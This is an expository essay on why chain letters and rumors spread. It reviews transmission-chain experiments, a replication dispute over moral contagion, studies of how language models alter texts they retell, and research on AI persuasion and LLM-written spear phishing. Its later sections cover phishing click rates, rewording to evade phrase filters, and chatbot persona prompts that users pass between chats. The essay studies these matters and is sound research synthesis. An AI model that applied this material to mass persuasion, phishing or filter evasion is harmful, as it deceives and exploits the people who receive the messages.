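People have to remember a rumor before they can repeat it aloud, so *Corpses, Maggots, Poodles and Rats* (Eriksson and Coultas, 2014) treats choosing to hear a story, remembering it and choosing to tell it as separate phases. The study used transmission chains, in which each participant receives the previous participant's version. In one experiment, participants only had to reproduce the story from memory. In another, they chose what to read and what to pass along. Disgusting stories survived better along the chain in both experiments.

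A similar experiment put 120 people in chains of three and tested a wider range of emotions. Participants recalled highly emotional legends more accurately than mild ones, and it made no difference whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant.

Live Science's *Why Some Urban Legends Go Viral* describes research that compared legends about survival, such as one about a spider in someone's hair, with legends about social relationships. People were willing to pass on both kinds but remembered the social ones for longer. Stubbersfield, Flynn and Tehrani (2017) consider five kinds of content especially helpful to stories: survival information, social information, emotion, ideas that slightly violate common sense, and stereotypes.

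Memory matters for spoken rumors, such as those about kidnappers in India, but people can forward a message without remembering it. The evidence about disgust originally came from Americans, as *Cross-Cultural Differences in Emotional Selection on Transmission of Information* (2016) points out, so it may not hold everywhere.

### Emotion in shared news

In the fall of 2008, two researchers used a program to check the New York Times home page every 15 minutes for three months. It recorded 6,956 articles, 20% of which reached the newspaper's most emailed list. Unlike a collection of chain letters, this sample includes texts that few people shared.

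Human raters scored 2,566 of the articles for several qualities. The researchers then estimated how much scoring one standard deviation above average on a quality changed an article's chance of reaching the list, controlling for its position on the page, its length and other factors.

| Quality | Change in chance of reaching the list |
|---|---|
| Anger | +34% |
| Awe | +30% |
| Practical value | +30% |
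| Interest | +25% |
| Anxiety | +21% |
| Surprise | +14% |
| Sadness | −16% |

For an article with a 20% chance, unusually high anger would raise the chance to about 27%, and unusually high sadness would lower it to about 17%. The researchers attributed this difference to arousal, since anger, awe and anxiety stir people to act, whereas sadness tends to make them passive.

They tested this in small experiments. In one, 45 people read about an airline that had damaged a band's guitars. In the version meant to cause more anger, the baggage handlers didn't seem to care and the airline refused to pay. Readers of this version rated their willingness to share it at 5.71 out of seven, compared with 3.37 for a milder version in which the airline offered to help pay. In another experiment, 47 people read about a woman who was recovering from a hand injury. Readers rated their willingness to share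 the story at 2.39 if she had been hurt in the September 11, 2001 attacks, and 3.80 if she had fallen down the stairs at her office.

These differences are large, but the stories in each pair differed in their facts as well as their emotional force. For example, a story about an airline refusing to pay for a broken guitar is also a more useful warning to other travelers.

Appeals for sick children seem to contradict the finding about sadness. One that began in 1989 asked people to send get-well cards to Craig Shergold, a dying boy, so that he could break a world record. VanArsdale reports that Shergold, who later recovered, had received 33 million cards by December 1990. The appeal was sad, but it also gave readers an easy way to help, which the newspaper's sad articles usually didn't.

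What people pass on also depends on the audience. Practical articles were more likely to reach the most-emailed list but slightly less likely to be among the articles mentioned by the most blogs. People who email an article usually have a particular friend or relative in mind, and a useful article is a good thing to send that person.

### Moral words and the letters X, Y and Z

In 2017 William Brady and four coauthors reported that tweets spread further if they contained words that are both moral and emotional, such as "kill," "protest" and "compassion." They analyzed 313,002 tweets about same-sex marriage, gun control and climate change. Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with about 20% more retweets, an effect they called moral contagion.

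Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced this result with the original data and tried the same method on six other sets of tweets. They found the effect in only two, one about COVID-19 and the other about the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 US election. When they controlled for factors such as the sender's number of followers, the increase per word fell from 15% to a statistically insignificant 1% in the COVID-19 tweets but stayed at 27% in the Mueller tweets.

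They also tested a deliberately absurd theory, that tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. The number of these letters predicted wider sharing in four of the six sets. In five of the six, it predicted sharing better than the number of moral-emotional words did.

The letter Y is not a plausible reason to retweet a message, so the exercise shows how easily a large set of tweets can produce a pattern that has nothing to do with persuasion. Part of the difficulty is that a few tweets receive an enormous number of retweets while most receive none. Researchers must decide whether to exclude the most retweeted ones, and Burton and colleagues found that such decisions could make the effect of moral words positive, negative or undetectable.

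Their failure to find the effect elsewhere doesn't refute the original result. Four of their six datasets lacked some of the information that Brady's group had used to adjust its estimates, and one included only tweets with more than 1,000 retweets, so it couldn't show what distinguishes tweets that spread from those that don't.

Later work supports the association but doesn't show that it always holds. Hendrix (2021), in *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter*, reported that a meta-analysis of all the available data had linked moral-emotional language to wider sharing. Brady, Rathje and colleagues, in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, also ran a preregistered direct replication of the 2017 study with a sample of 849,266. Preregistration makes it harder to choose a favorable analysis afterward, but it can't rule out that people who use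 moral language differ from other users in ways that also attract retweets.

*The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a study of Chinese social media, concludes that moral contagion is "conditional, not universal." Moral-emotional words spread widely when people blamed individuals. On questions of governance, their effect weakened or reversed once the analysis accounted for very active users. Ordinary users gained more from emotional language than verified accounts and institutions did.

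### Noticing, believing, keeping and forwarding

A recipient has to notice a message first, and may then believe it, keep it and forward it. A phrase that makes any of these steps more likely can increase the number of copies.

Suppose that 100 people receive a luck letter with a quota of 20 copies. Half of them read it, 20 of those 50 keep it, and five of those 20 eventually send their copies. The compliance rate is 5% and the reproduction number is 1.0. A new title could make the letter spread without making it any more convincing. If the title gets 60 people to read the letter and the later rates stay the same, 24 people keep it and six send copies, raising the reproduction number to 1.2.

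"Do not send money" probably worked at this early stage, by keeping readers from mistaking luck letters for money letters and throwing them away. Other wording encouraged people to keep the letter. A note that teenage girls passed around in class in 1998 began, "You touched this letter so you have to keep it!" VanArsdale observes that people in luck letters who are late in passing the letter on usually suffer lesser misfortunes, while those who destroy or lose it die. Keeping the letter matters because a reader who does nothing today may think of it again after, for example, a car accident next week.

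Studies often measure only one of these steps or combine several. The Duke students had to read every legend, so we can't tell from their answers which ones they would have noticed. Experiments with retelling from memory measure a kind of keeping. Retweets and most-emailed lists combine noticing with forwarding, since few people will email an article that few people open, however good it is.

Believing a message is the least necessary step in passing it on. In Heath and colleagues' experiment, students were most willing to pass on the most disgusting versions of a story, even though they found them the least plausible. Plausibility helped when other qualities were equal, but a story that was strong enough in other ways could spread without it.

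A reader who doubts a warning may also forward it as a precaution. Suppose Ruth thinks there is one chance in 100 that a virus warning is true, and that a friend who caught the virus would lose ten hours of work. If the warning would prevent this, sending it saves the friend an average of six minutes and takes Ruth a few seconds. But she leaves out the time her friends will spend reading the warning, worrying about it and sending it to others.

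A person who has had good luck since receiving a luck letter may pass it on out of kindness. Others just pass on the copy they received to get rid of it, which a Russian letter from 1990 calls a "neutral" act.

Consideration for friends can also stop a chain. VanArsdale notes that people rarely send the same joke or letter to someone they know has already seen it. Immunization may therefore come partly from senders who don't want to annoy their friends, as well as from recipients who are tired of copying.

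### The celebrity chain letter of 1990

In 1990 a luck letter circulated among American journalists, entertainers and executives, many of whom would have been embarrassed to admit they believed in it. VanArsdale traces it to a story that newspapers printed in 1948, about rich financiers who had met at a Chicago hotel in 1923 and later went bankrupt, went to prison or died by suicide. By 1966 somebody had added the golfer Gene Sarazen, who was still doing well, and a new moral: "Stop worrying about your business and get out and play more golf."

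Around 1969, someone placed an old luck letter with a quota of five copies beneath a golf story. The related Luck by Mail letters, which circulated without the story, soon died out. The golf story kept this letter circulating, and by 1988 it included an instruction to "have a wonderful, efficient secretary" make the copies.

In 1990, people dropped the golf story and began enclosing copies of the cover letters that earlier senders had written. These were mostly on company stationery and named the five people each sender was mailing the letter to. The five surviving packets contain between 17 and 48 cover letters. In December 1990, the magazine *Spy* published a chart of more than 165 people the letter had passed through.

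Many senders joked about their own superstition. One wrote, "Tell me why I am doing this." Others admitted that the names on the list attracted them. A Canadian government official wrote, "With sponsors like this - pass it on," and a British architect thought the list might contain a useful business contact.

VanArsdale concludes that people forwarded the letter mainly to display a connection with important people. A person who had received it from someone famous could show this to five others by forwarding the packet, and the jokes let the person do so without looking gullible. Some journalists at the time instead believed the senders when they said they feared bad luck.

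The luck letter's history suggests that people passed it on more for status than out of fear. Its wording had barely changed since the 1960s, and it became a sensation only after people attached the cover letters. The threat was also mild, promising only bad luck to whoever broke the chain. But the letter had reached a new group of people at about the same time, and some of them may really have been nervous. We can't tell from their jokes, since people would have had reason to joke whether they were afraid or showing off.

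Earlier letters offered a weaker form of the same reward. A luck letter from 1926 lists 113 names, beginning with Japanese naval officers and ending with silent film stars. The list was much less convincing than a signed letter on company stationery, because anyone could have typed the names.

Scientific American's opinion piece *Share This* suggests that people similarly use chain posts on social media to show others who they are and what they believe. It also argues that hand-copied chain letters were persuasive partly because recipients could assume that anyone who took the trouble to copy one believed in it. On this view, photocopiers weakened chain letters by making them easier to copy. This is plausible, but easier copying helped the letters more than it hurt them, since the photocopied Death-Lottery letter outlasted every other type.

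### Why the causes remain uncertain

Looking only at successful texts can make a useless feature seem important. Suppose people write 1,000 chain letters with threats and 100 without, and 1% of each kind spreads widely. A collector will find ten successful letters with threats and one without. Threats will be in 91% of the successful letters even though they made no difference. To see this, the collector would need to know how many letters of each kind failed, but people throw failed letters away.

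Features also occur together, as General Walsh's death and the quota of 20 did, which makes their effects hard to separate. Rewriting a message to change one feature doesn't entirely solve this problem. When Heath and colleagues made legends more disgusting, they also made them sadder, more infuriating and less believable. They could adjust statistically only for the changes they had thought to measure.

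The experiments above tested the emotional content of stories, which is only part of a chain letter. None of them varied a copy quota, a threat against people who break the chain, or a false claim of official backing. The comparison of phrases in Facebook status updates is more relevant and measured real copying, but nobody assigned the phrases at random.

A better experiment would send different wordings to people chosen at random and count the copies each person sent. It would also have to track who received those copies, because wording can affect whom people choose. A letter copied many times to people who have already seen it may spread less than one copied fewer times to people who haven't.

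Such an experiment would have to be very large. Under the One-in-a-Hundred Rule, a luck letter can take over if compliance rises from 5% to 6%. By the usual formula for comparing two percentages, an 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 8,100 recipients for each version. The experiments on disgusting legends and damaged guitars each had fewer than 50 participants, so they could detect large differences in what people say they would share, but not the small differences in compliance that can decide which chain letter survives.

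## What language models keep and change when they pass a text on

People who forwarded the Good Times warning used an email program to copy it, whereas a language model writes out its own version. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing from those that are likely given its instructions, the text it received and what it has written so far. If it is told to quote the text, the most likely next word is usually the next word of the original, but if it is told to summarize, many other words would also be suitable.

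Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that small open models have separate mechanisms for copying exact wording and copying meaning. Some attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier in the text, copy one token at a time and can reproduce nonsense. Others copy the meanings of whole words, and the model also needs them for translation. When the researchers switched off 32 of the token-copying heads in one model and had it repeat a sentence, it changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and rearranged other phrases, but kept the meaning.

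### Stories retold by a chatbot

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, tested ChatGPT on material from five experiments in which psychologists had measured what people keep when they retell stories. They asked the January 2023 version to summarize the material, allowing it to omit information, then gave each summary back to it with the same request. Each chain had three steps, and they ran five chains per experiment.

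| Content that survived better | Content that survived worse | Difference in share retained |
|---|---|---|
| Fits a gender stereotype (a wife cooks for her husband's boss) | Doesn't fit (she goes out for drinks first) | 6 points |
| Negative (a seat beside a man with a nasty cold) | Positive (an upgrade to business class) | 12 points |
| Social (a student's affair with a professor) | Nonsocial (the student oversleeps) | 32 points |
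| Threatening (a shoe strap can cause sprained ankles) | Merely negative or neutral (the shoe may smell) | 52 points |
| Negative, social or biologically strange (hairs turn into spiders) | Other parts of invented creation myths | 8 points |

All five differences were in the same direction as in people. The flight story also had ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, and ChatGPT mostly interpreted these negatively. Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute the biases to the training data, since people wrote most of it and prefer to pass on this kind of content.

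Five chains that start from the same story show that ChatGPT treated that story consistently, but not that it favors negative or social content in general. The large effect for threats could also be due to relevance, because the shoe facts were supposed to help a friend decide whether to buy the shoes, and a sprained ankle matters more to that decision than a smell. Most of the changes happened in the first summary, so the later steps added little.

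### Looser instructions, stronger attractors

Longer chains show where a text ends up after many small changes. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 50-step chains with six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama and Mistral. Each chain started from one of 20 human-written texts (scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments) and used one of three tasks: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write something new inspired by it, or continue it. They ran each combination of model, text and task five times, for a total of 1,800 chains.

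At every step, software scored the text's toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length. The researchers then fitted a straight line to the scores:

final score = *a* + *s* × initial score

Differences between the starting texts survive in full if *s* is 1, and every text ends up at the same score if *s* is 0. For values in between, the attractor is at *a* ÷ (1 − *s*), and its strength is 1 − *s*.

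Suppose that *a* is 0.4 and *s* is 0.2 on the positivity scale, which runs from −1 to 1. An angry text that starts at −0.8 ends at 0.24, and a cheerful one that starts at 0.9 ends at 0.58. The attractor is at 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, with a strength of 0.8. This is a numerical version of Sperber's idea that copiers pull different versions toward the same form.

Continuing a text produced the strongest attractors and rephrasing it produced the weakest. One chain began with a furious message ending a friendship with someone who had mocked the writer's service in Vietnam. After 50 rephrasings by GPT-3.5, the message still ended the friendship but was much politer. It became an essay on forming "genuine connections" in the inspiration task and a tribute to a dead friend in the continuation task.

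These tasks differ in other ways besides how much freedom they allow, so the researchers also asked one model to make changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom again meant stronger attractors, except for length. Toxicity had the strongest attractors of the four properties and fell quickly to almost zero. The straight line is a rough approximation, however, because it allows only one attractor, and with two of the Llama models positivity moved toward two separate values.

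The result of a single rewrite can be a poor guide to the result of many. In the inspiration task, Mistral-7B's first outputs were less toxic than Llama3-8B's, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic.

The exact wording can also settle into a repeating pattern. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase sentences 15 times in a row and found that they tended to alternate between two versions. In one example, GPT-4o-mini wrote that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" in round seven, "acts as a protection" in round eight and "serves as a safeguard" again in round nine. Switching between four models during the chain didn't stop this, which suggests that different models share some preferences. The procedure probably encouraged repetition, though, because the researchers kept the most likely of ten paraphrases at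 each round.

Language models can change facts even when their task is to preserve them. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. In the original version of one news story translated through Thai, a lorry driver was fined after his load fell on a passing car worth £50,000. By round ten, a bus had received the fine, and by round 100, a small car was receiving $50,000 in compensation. Translating through French distorted the texts much less. Stricter instructions and less randomness in the model's choice of words also preserved more of the facts. With almost no randomness, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady.

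### Whether the early biases hold in newer models

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) asked a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to share "the important parts" of a text with the next AI agent. Each run repeated this for 100 steps, and they did 100 runs for each text.

A 195-word news article about library repairs shrank to about 50 words. Of the 26 details the researchers tracked, an average of 8.8 survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived, and sums of money and quantities usually did. Dates and people's names survived less often, while quotations, percentages, lengths of time and hedges such as "likely to increase" mostly disappeared within a few steps. Some of these categories contained only one detail, so the exact ranking may not apply to other texts.

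The same researchers wrote five versions of a post about changing jobs, each expressing a different emotion. After 100 steps, another model judged whether the original emotion was still the main one.

| Emotion | Still the main emotion after 100 steps | After one more rewrite, for a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
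| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Anxiety and anger had little advantage over joy, so these results give little support to a general bias toward negative content. The result for disgust was the opposite of what experiments with people found. The last column suggests that the audience matters too. A frightening message could stay frightening through a long series of models but become hopeful when a model rewrites it for a person.

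Products that people already use also tone down negative emotions. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) examined 41,331 summaries of American political news produced by the AI features of three web browsers. The summaries reduced anger in 56% of the articles that expressed it and added anger to 2% of the others. They reduced fear in 21% of the articles that expressed it and added fear to 12% of the others. Of the articles with clickbait or sensationalism, 87% had summaries without any.

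These results are consistent with the 2023 experiment, which counted the facts that survived but did not score their tone. A summary can still mention the sprained ankles in a less alarming tone. This may explain the weaker result for fear, since a calm list of dangers can still be frightening. But neither of the newer studies reran the 2023 stories, so it is unclear whether current models would favor the same facts.

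The evidence that models drop qualifications is stronger. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, a 2025 comparison of summaries of 100 medical articles, found that the odds of an overly general conclusion were almost five times as high in summaries by models as in those by people. The problem was worse in newer models such as ChatGPT-4o. Rewriting can also make a text less confident. When Ghafouri and Ferrara started with ten texts that ranged from very hesitant to absolutely certain, all ten ended up moderately confident.

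Results from chains that mix people and models are harder to apply to forwarding, because most of these studies are about creative writing. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) compared networks of people, networks of GPT-4o and networks with equal numbers of both, in which every participant had to elaborate on a story. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) gave a person one of four jobs (planning, writing, reviewing or revising) and AI the other three. Participants in both studies were supposed to change the text, whereas someone who forwards a luck letter is supposed to pass it on unchanged.

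### A luck letter after five rewrites

The following example is invented, not actual model output. In it, a letter of the Death-Lottery type passes through five models, each instructed to summarize what it receives.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | This letter has been around the world nine times. Mail 20 copies to people who need luck, and you will have good luck within four days. Mr. Diso mailed his and won $2 million. General Walsh broke the chain and died. Do not send money. It works. |
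| Rewrite 1 | This letter has been around the world nine times. Mail 20 copies and you will have good luck within four days. Mr. Diso did and won $2 million. General Walsh didn't and died. |
| Rewrite 2 | A letter that has been around the world promises good luck to anyone who mails 20 copies. Mr. Diso won $2 million, but General Walsh broke the chain and died. |
| Rewrite 3 | A worldwide chain letter promises luck to people who mail 20 copies. It mentions a man who won $2 million and another who died. |
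| Rewrite 4 | A worldwide chain letter asks people to mail 20 copies, promising luck and warning of misfortune. |
| Rewrite 5 | A worldwide chain letter uses promises of luck and warnings of misfortune to get people to send copies. |

The losses roughly follow the order in the library article. The four days disappear, then the names, then the numbers. A real model might make most of these cuts at once, as ChatGPT did in 2023.

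The second rewrite makes the change that matters most for copying by turning "Mail 20 copies" into a statement about what the letter promises. The quota survives two more rewrites, but no longer as an instruction, so the fifth version accurately describes a chain letter without being one.

To keep spreading by its own wording, the letter would need an instruction that still addresses the reader, a clear indication of what to copy, and a reason that persuades some hosts to comply. It could lose the names and the sum of money, and also the threat if the promise were persuasive enough. Losing the number of copies to send would be more serious. At 5% compliance, if the request became "send this to your friends" and each complying host sent three copies instead of 20, the reproduction number would fall from 1.0 to 0.15.

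None of the chains described above tested this, because the researchers passed every output to the next model themselves. A text that had lost its request for copies would have been passed on just as reliably as one that still had it. The experiments provide evidence about attraction but very little about selection between competing texts.

Paraphrase should make selection on wording harder. Suppose that "Do not send money" raises a letter's reproduction number from 1.0 to 1.2, as in VanArsdale's example, but that each model has a one-in-four chance of leaving the phrase out. A letter with the phrase then produces an average of 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9 letters that still have it, so the phrase dies out even though it helps letters spread. For the phrase itself to spread, it would have to survive in more than five-sixths of copies, since 1.2 × 5/6 = 1.0.

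A phrase that models tend to add could become common even if it doesn't help the letter spread. When models keep rewriting the letters, attraction may therefore explain more of the wording than selection does. The theme of luck in return for copies could last long after every sentence of the original had gone. It would also be hard to work out which letter came from which, because the models would have removed the odd names and mistakes that link VanArsdale's letters. Two unrelated letters might even look related if the same model had rewritten both.

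Selection could still act on the content that survives paraphrase. When Ghafouri and Ferrara put four arguments about a policy in one text, 25% of the content of the persuasive arguments survived, compared with 14% for the weaker ones. The gap was small or absent when each argument was passed on alone. A model summarizing a page with two chain letters might leave out the less persuasive one.

### When the copy is exact

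A model with access to an email program can forward a message instead of paraphrasing it, and the program will copy every character. The model then affects only whether the message is sent and who receives it, so a small advantage in wording could build up over many generations, as it did in photocopied luck letters.

Models can also quote word for word, and the token-copying heads that Feucht and colleagues found would let them reproduce even a garbled name. A text can include an instruction to copy it exactly, as the luck letter of 1974 did.

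Models copy a document less reliably when they have to edit it as they write it out. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* describes a 2026 test of 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 fields, from computer code to music notation. Even the best models had damaged an average of 25% of the content after 20 interactions. If the damage built up at a steady rate, each interaction spoiled about 1.4% of what was left (0.986²⁰ ≈ 0.75). The errors were few but severe, and the models gave no sign that they had made them. A model that only has to repeat a one-page letter should do better.

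## Messages written by language models and carried by people

A language model can also write a message that people then copy and pass on. The author of a chain letter had to use one wording for everybody, but a model can write a different version for each recipient, in many languages. It can imitate the style of someone the recipient knows, and in a chat it can answer a doubtful reader's questions.

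Researchers have tested some of these abilities, but they have nearly always measured whether people changed their minds or clicked on a link, not whether they passed the message on. An email whose link is clicked by half its recipients still has a reproduction number of zero if none of them forwards it.

### Conversations that answer doubts

Someone who doubted a luck letter's story about General Walsh had nobody to ask. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured how much conversation adds to persuasion. Nearly 77,000 British adults chatted with one of 19 models about a political issue and rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, while a conversation with the same model, lasting about nine minutes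 on average, moved them by 9.0.

The models persuaded people most when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence. This instruction moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. But it often made the models less accurate. In one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the model was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims were probably a side effect of the instruction and not the reason it worked, since telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive.

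A chain letter may not benefit much from this ability to supply facts. A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The models won by 4.6 points. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Much of the models' advantage therefore came from how much they wrote, and people usually forward short messages.

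The models' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later. The fading would matter less for a chain letter, because a reader who is convinced for only an afternoon can send 20 copies in that time.

A bigger obstacle is that a persuaded person can't easily pass on the conversation that persuaded them. They can send a friend the transcript, but it deals with their own doubts, and the friend may have different ones.

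### Tailoring the message to the reader

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold short online debates with either GPT-4 or another person. Half of the opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this information had 81% higher odds of increasing a participant's agreement than a human opponent without it, and was the more persuasive of the two in 64% of the debates where they were not equally persuasive. Without the information, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a person.

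Measuring the effect of tailoring requires a direct comparison between GPT-4 with the information and GPT-4 without it. The paper originally reported that this difference was statistically significant, but in September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported a calculation error in *Author Correction*. The corrected estimate is 49% higher odds with tailoring, but the plausible range runs from slightly lower odds to more than double. The much larger study in *Science* found that tailoring added only 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5.

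Tailoring seems to matter more in phishing, which uses deceptive emails to get people to click on a link. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) tested emails on 112 people, and *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 101.

| Type of email | Share who clicked, 2023 study | Share who clicked, 2026 study |
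|---|---|---|
| Generic phishing email | 19–28% | 12% |
| Written by a model alone | 30–44% | 54% |
| Written by people with expert methods | 69–79% | 54% |
| Written by a model with human help | 43–81% | 56% |

The models seem to have caught up with the experts, but the groups were small. The newer study had about 25 people in each group, so from sampling error alone, the true rate behind the 54% result could be from about 35% to 73%. The tailored emails may also have been better written than the generic ones, so tailoring may not explain the whole gap between 12% and 54%.

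In a field experiment with about 7,700 people, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues compared tailored phishing emails written by a model with generic ones written by people and by models (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*). Tailoring almost tripled the click rate, and the generic emails did equally well whether people or models wrote them. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the team work, gives the increase as 2.4 times and reports that emails crafted by people still did best. The participants knew they were in a study and had received security training, which probably reduced the number of clicks. Tailoring cost about three cents per email.

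These results are compatible with the weak effect of tailoring in debates. Researchers paid the debaters to take part, so GPT-4 didn't have to get their attention. An email has to stand out among dozens of others, and mentioning the recipient's work may be enough. Tailoring would then help a chain letter mostly by getting more people to read it.

A stranger starting a chain would gain from imitating someone the recipient knows. Once recipients forward the message, imitation adds little because each copy comes from a friend, just as the ILOVEYOU worm's emails came from a friend's account.

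### New wordings and new languages

The chain letter writers VanArsdale describes could test a new wording only by mailing it. The *Science* study tested a way to choose between wordings in advance. At each turn of a conversation, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of two open models, but only about 0.6 points to the effect of commercial models.

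The second model had learned from more than 56,000 conversations in which the researchers measured changes of opinion. It therefore selected replies that changed minds, which may not be the replies that people would forward. Selecting those would require records of what people had passed on, like the ones Adamic and colleagues had from Facebook.

Constant rewording could also help a message get past filters that look for a fixed phrase, as new subject lines did for the ILOVEYOU worm. It would help less against immunization if people are tired of requests to send copies, since they would still recognize the request in new words.

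None of these experiments tested translation, which would probably help a letter spread. The South American half of the Death-Lottery letter could reach English speakers only after somebody had translated it. A chatbot can now translate a letter in seconds for anyone who asks, so the letter could reach people who have never seen one like it. Translation might change the stories, but most luck letters kept circulating after worse changes.

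### From belief to action

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring compliance in two experiments, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To count as a signer, a participant had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

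Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, there was almost no correlation (0.05) between how much the conversations changed people's opinions and how much they increased signing. In the second experiment, giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst of eight ways to get them to sign. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the techniques.

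The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A study of whether a message changes beliefs therefore may not show whether people will copy it. A chain letter needs only a few people to comply, and these may more often be people who already half believe it than converted skeptics.

Signing is still not forwarding. Unlike the signers of the Iraq petition, these participants did not have to send anything to their friends.

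*AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) reports a study in which about 1,200 American adults read a text about climate change and plastic or discussed the subject with a chatbot. Their willingness to share information barely changed, while that of simulated participants, played by a language model, changed much more. This result suggests that simulated recipients would comply too easily to replace people in the very large experiments that chain letters require.

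Model-written texts may also lack some of the qualities that make people share a message. According to *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, messages written by people were typically more emotionally vivid and personally engaging.

### A message tailored to the wrong person

Unlike a phishing email, a chain letter has to work on the recipient's friends as well as the recipient. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, tested tailored messages on people they were not tailored to. In each of two experiments, about 650 Americans saw six short posts asking for donations to cancer charities, half written by GPT-4.5 and half by people. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the participant's age, gender, politics and religion, and some were tailored to the opposite profile. For example, an older, right-leaning, religious man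 might see a post meant for a young, left-leaning, nonreligious woman.

These are the average ratings of persuasiveness in the second experiment, on a seven-point scale:

| Author | Generic | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to the opposite profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 4.94 | 4.93 | 4.55 |
| People | 4.40 | 4.53 | 4.44 |

Readers found GPT-4.5's tailored posts no more persuasive than its generic ones, and they found mismatched posts, where the tailoring was wrong, clearly less persuasive. Posts by human writers showed no such drop, perhaps because the writers had tailored them less heavily. Tailored posts did attract more money in this experiment, receiving 13.7% of what participants could give, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for mismatched ones.

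Slightly lower compliance among later recipients could undo a tailored letter's strong start. In an invented example, a generic letter has a quota of 20 copies and a compliance rate of 5%, so every 20 letters lead to 20 more. Of the first 20 readers of a tailored version, 10% comply, and they send 40 copies. But those copies suit the first readers better than their friends, and only 4% of later recipients comply. The reproduction number is then 20 × 0.04 = 0.8, and the 40 letters lead to 32, then 26, 20 and 16. By the fifth generation, the tailored letter produces fewer copies than the generic one.

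The real penalty would probably be smaller than in the experiments, because friends tend to resemble each other and few people send their letters to someone with the opposite profile. Each sender could also restore the advantage by asking a chatbot to tailor the letter again, but that adds work, and the chatbot might drop the request for copies. The simpler solution in luck letters was to include several testimonials that suited different readers.

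### Suspicion and filters

Experiments so far show little sign that people distrust text that seems machine-written, though they may come to. Participants who debated GPT-4 recognized it about three-quarters of the time, yet those who thought they were debating an AI moved further toward their opponent's side. Salvi and colleagues caution that the causation may run the other way, since participants might have guessed "AI" because the arguments were good. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) reports no significant effect in its main preregistered test. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labeling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive.

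People may be less willing to forward a chatbot's message than to accept its argument, because forwarding puts their own reputation at stake. They may not want to send friends a message that looks as if they couldn't be bothered to write it.

Filters have improved too. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an earlier version of the newer phishing study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected well above 90% of phishing emails with few false alarms. A filter that blocked 90% of a chain letter's copies would cut its reproduction number from 1.2 to 0.12. A criminal can make up for blocked emails by sending ten times as many at three cents each, but a person forwarding a letter probably doesn't have ten times as many friends to send it to. However, the model was checking for malicious intent, which a sincere appeal from a friend may not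 show.

### Chatbot texts that users carried between chats

The closest case to a chain letter appeared in 2025. Some chatbot users posted texts online for other people to paste into their own chats, where the chatbot would then take on a particular persona. The best-known account is *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), an essay on the web forum LessWrong.

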